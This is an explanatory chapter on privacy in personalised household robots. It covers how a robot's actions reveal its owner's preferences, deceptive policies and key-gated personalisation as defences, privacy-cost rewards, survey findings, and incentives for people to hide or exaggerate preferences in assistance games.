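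## Preferences people want to keep from others

A robot that learns someone's preferences can reveal them by acting on them in front of other people, even when it is only carrying coffee the way its owner likes it. People may be happy for a robot to know that they take medicine at eight or can no longer manage the stairs, but not want a visitor, an employer or a daughter to find out. A robot that clears a hallway without working out where its owner wants to go avoids this problem because it has no preference to reveal.

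### How behaviour gives a preference away

Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, point out that people near a robot may infer its user's health, routines or preferences from how it treats the user, without seeing any data. They can learn about the user from the robot's choices, just as the robot learned from the user's. The robot's choices may even reveal more, because robots make fewer careless ones. If a person with β = 1 takes the long route once, a visitor's belief that the person minds the laptop rises from 0.5 to 0.77. If a robot that knows the person's preference makes the same trip with β = 3, the belief rises to 0.95.

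The visitor also has to know what the robot does for everyone. A coffee robot with a belief of 0.5 takes the long route anyway, so seeing it do so may reveal nothing. The short route reveals more, because the robot takes it only when its belief is below one third, which suggests it has learned that its owner doesn't mind. A robot therefore reveals the most when it departs from its standard behaviour.

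Hiding the raw data doesn't prevent this. *Embodied AI Requires a Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that blurs faces in its camera images but keeps logs of its movements. Logs of frequent, precise trips to fetch anti-tremor medication suggest that someone in the home has Parkinson's disease. Observers can also be wrong, for the same reasons that robots can. A visitor who doesn't think of the carpet may conclude that the owner worries about the laptop.

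Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, prove that the standard way of making a robot less predictable doesn't hide its preferences. The method picks the most random behaviour that still earns a chosen minimum reward. This is noisily rational behaviour with a lower β, and lowering β doesn't change which options look better. For any minimum above what acting at random would earn, an observer who sees enough of the behaviour can recover the full ranking of the robot's possible ways of behaving.

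In the coffee example, lowering β to 0.3 makes the robot take the long route 65% of the time for an owner who minds and 43% of the time for one who doesn't. A regular visitor could still tell the two owners apart, and the owner who minds gets an average reward of −2.71 per trip instead of −2. In Chirra and colleagues' simulations, ten demonstrations were enough for an observer to learn a reward function whose best policy did almost as well as the true one's.

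Adding noise during training doesn't reliably help either. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested eight training methods based on differential privacy, which limits how much a small change in the reward function can change the result. They used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards in 24 small grid worlds. The reconstructions were about as far from the true rewards with strong privacy settings as with none. The noise therefore added little protection, though the reconstructions weren't necessarily accurate.

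Chirra and colleagues propose that the agent mislead observers instead. Their algorithm favours behaviour that differs from the best behaviour, as long as the true reward stays above a set minimum. In three simulated environments, the better version of the algorithm kept the average correlation between the true reward and the one an observer recovered between 0.03 and 0.30. The researchers had security work in mind, such as rangers who don't want their patrols to show poachers where the animals are. In a home, misleading observers can mean doing things the person dislikes. A robot that took each coffee route half the time would hide whether its owner minds the laptop, but an owner who does mind would lose an average of 1 in reward per trip.

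### Tying personal behaviour to a key

Another approach is to let the robot show a person's preferences only when that person is using it. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, start from the problem that anyone with access to a personalised robot can run it and watch what it does. Their system, PRoP, gives each user a key, such as a password converted into a string of bits. A small neural network turns the key k into a list of numbers δ(k), which rescale the signals entering a layer of the robot's own network:

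output = f(W · diag(δ(k)) · z + b)

z is the layer's input, W and b are its ordinary weights and biases, f is a fixed nonlinear function, and diag(δ(k)) multiplies each element of z by the matching number in δ(k). Without a key, the robot skips this multiplication.

Training rewards the personalised behaviour when the key is right and the standard behaviour when the key is missing or wrong. Training can't cover every wrong key, so it uses a random sample and adds keys that are almost right. Without the almost-right keys, an attacker might change a key one bit at a time and watch the robot's behaviour move towards the owner's preferences.

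In simulations with 128-bit keys, averaged over 100 runs, PRoP generally personalised better and leaked less than two standard networks, including when the key was wrong by a single bit. In an image-labelling test, one network served about 16 users before its performance began to fall. Twelve people then ordered sandwiches from a real robot arm, this time with 32-bit keys. The arm assembled the sandwiches using each person's own key, a random key and a key with one wrong bit. On average, PRoP leaked least and personalised best, but it leaked significantly less than only one of the two alternatives and did not personalise significantly better than both.

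| Who wants to know the preference | Does the key stop them? |
|---|---|
| Another user with no key or a wrong one | Usually |
| Someone who copies the robot's network | Perhaps, but there is no proof |
| Someone who steals or imitates the key | No |
| A company that kept the training data | No |
| A visitor who watches while the owner uses the robot | No |

Someone with a copy of the network could try keys until the robot did something non-standard. At a million guesses a second, trying every 32-bit key would take about 72 minutes. Trying every 128-bit key is infeasible, but people choose guessable passwords, which shortens the search. Christie and colleagues imitate encryption instead of using it because, in their tests, fully encrypted computation was up to ten million times slower.

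Keeping the preference from a visitor is harder, because the owner wants the robot to act on it while the visitor is there. The robot could ignore the key whenever a visitor is present, but then the owner would get standard service during the visit. A visitor who had seen the robot behave differently before might also wonder why it had changed.

### Giving the robot a privacy cost

A robot could instead weigh each disclosure against the help it makes possible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on robots and privacy, propose that it maximise the expected value of

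Σ γᵗ [R(s, a) − λ · C(s, I, a)]

R is the task reward, C is the privacy cost, and λ is how much this person cares about privacy relative to the task. I is what the robot has inferred about the person. The privacy cost includes I because a robot that notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen can conclude that someone has diabetes, even if no single object reveals this. The state s includes who the information is about, who would receive it and on what terms, since people may tell a doctor what they would not tell a neighbour.

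The robot learns C and λ as it would in an assistance game. It can learn from an instruction never to look at the papers on a desk, an objection such as "That's private", or a gesture such as turning the robot away. Zhang and colleagues argue that it has to learn this way because most people can't describe their boundaries in advance. They report no experiments.

A preference about privacy can itself be private, because stating it can reveal some of what the person wants to hide. Suppose 10% of people have a medical condition, and 80% of them tell the robot to stay out of the bathroom cabinet, compared with 20% of everyone else. Anyone who hears the request can raise their estimate of the probability that the person has the condition from 10% to 31%.

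A cautious default reduces this leak. Suppose the robot stays out of every cabinet unless invited, and only half of those who wouldn't mind invite it. The absence of an invitation then raises the probability to only 0.14, because many people with nothing to hide have also said nothing. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends conservative defaults that people can see and reverse, since some feel safer with monitoring and others refuse it even when it could help them.

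Learning from objections has another problem. People usually say "That's private" after the robot has said or done the wrong thing, when the listener has already heard it. The formula also needs the inference I to calculate how bad making that inference would be. The resulting penalty can stop a robot from acting on a diagnosis, but the robot has to make the diagnosis before it can calculate the penalty.

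Fan and colleagues assign each setting one of four privacy levels, from a park to a bedroom or bathroom, so the robot doesn't have to learn a person's boundaries. In a private office, the robot plans its route with a high penalty for entering sensitive areas. In a bathroom, it may switch off its camera and rely on a laser scanner. These rules don't require people to disclose their preferences, but they treat everyone in the same setting alike. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* found a "critical deficit" in how well language models handle privacy in physical settings, so they may not supply better defaults.

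### What people say they would share

Surveys suggest that people's willingness to share information depends heavily on what it is and who gets it. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Comfort and Data Sharing With Artificial Companion Robots Among an Online Cohort*, surveyed 1,082 adults with an average age of 64. About 53% would probably or definitely want a companion robot to read their facial expressions, but only 15% were at least somewhat comfortable with it recording their conversations. Respondents most often chose themselves, a partner and a medical provider to receive this information.

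Studies of home monitoring without robots found a similar pattern. *In-Home Monitoring and Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults* (Choi, 2019) reports interviews with 170 people at senior centres in South Korea. 13.5% did not want to share their information with anyone, and the group preferred sharing with family and hospitals over researchers, government agencies or insurers. In a US web survey of 1,518 people, described in *Sensors*, respondents found information about toileting the least acceptable to share, and insurers and the government the least acceptable recipients. People with disabilities were more willing to share, especially those who needed help with bathing, dressing or eating. They may value monitoring more or feel they have less choice.

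*Privacy Agents* (2024) cites research in which people in care settings tended to trust healthcare staff more than relatives with health information. It also cites a study that found only moderate concern about social robots and privacy. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study of care homes, participants saw the appeal of personalised conversation but put privacy first, partly because they did not trust the robot's abilities.

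People may not tell a robot the same things they say in a survey. Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, had 50 people sort pipe fittings beside a robot arm that made small talk. For half of them, the robot shared more about itself, including invented conversations with other people. The researchers expected this to encourage openness, but these participants revealed less about themselves (p = 0.042). The gap narrowed when the robot asked a direct question. One participant thought the robot would repeat their words to another worker, and said, "So I didn't say anything afterwards". Privacy is only one possible explanation. Pineda and colleagues also suggest that the robot's stories may have seemed insincere or been a poor fit for an industrial arm.

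### When it pays to stay silent

In an assistance game, a person who understands how the robot learns has no reason to keep information from it, because the two share one reward function. They can still share one when the person wants privacy from others. A designer can include a visitor's beliefs in the state of the world, and the person's dislike of being found out in the reward function. The person then gains by telling the robot everything, including what to hide. The two no longer share one reward function when the robot also serves someone else, such as a carer who wants to know about every fall.

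Suppose an older woman finds the stairs difficult, and a robot could give her help worth 2 if it knew. If her daughter found out and moved her to a care home, the loss to her would be 20. Telling the robot is worth 2 − 20q, where q is the chance that telling it leads to the move, so she does better to hide the problem if q is above 10%. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* reports that older people were reluctant to share sensor data that might lead others to question their independence. Even if the robot would never tell her daughter, the woman has reason to hide the problem if she can't be sure of that.

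Her silence can also mislead the robot. If she avoids the stairs whenever it is nearby, and the robot treats her behaviour as a free choice, it will infer that she prefers to stay downstairs. It might then bring her things down and never offer the help she wants.

### When it pays to exaggerate

People who share a robot may also have reason to misreport what they want, even if they have no secrets. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is "no longer fully cooperative". One common learning method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations, feature by feature. A person can pull that average towards what they want by demonstrating something more extreme than they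 actually want.

For example, Ana wants the robot to pass 40 centimetres from the laptop, and Ben, who is in more of a hurry, wants 20. A demonstration can show any distance from 0 to 100 centimetres.

| | Ana shows | Ben shows | Robot keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Only Ben exaggerates | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Both exaggerate | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Ana gets exactly what she wants in the last row because she has more room to exaggerate than Ben, who can't show a distance below zero. The robot ends up with a false idea of what each of them wants.

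Changing the learning method can't remove the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about collective choice that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. If each person has a best demonstration regardless of what the others do, the robot's method must be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose. They also show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration for the common method, so people can't count on manipulation being too hard to work out.

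In an earlier paper of the same name, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated one person sharing a robot with two different partners in turn. The person did best by demonstrating honestly when the partner wanted something similar, but a misleading demonstration was better when the partner wanted something quite different.

People also have more reason to be honest when they have to live with the results of their demonstrations. If Ana has to carry her own coffee 80 centimetres from the laptop every morning to influence the robot, she loses time by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying if people care enough about the direct results of what they demonstrate. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that gave a voter a reason to vote dishonestly fell from a third to a ninth when the voter cared as much about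 the direct result of the vote as about the robot's later choice. This favours learning from everyday chores over special training sessions. But the incentive to be honest weakens the longer the robot will be in use, because people may accept a few inconvenient mornings in exchange for years of getting their way.

The woman on the stairs needs control over what reaches her daughter. In *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services*, homebound older adults generally saw benefits in sharing data with their carers but wanted the device to ask each time. They wanted to be able to hold back "potentially embarrassing" activities, and their preferences could change from day to day. If the device follows their answers, they can tell it things they don't want the carer to know. A refusal could still arouse suspicion if the carer usually gets a report. But some participants also said they wouldn't bother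 to share things their carers would find uninteresting, and a missing report reveals less when people often hold back trivial things.
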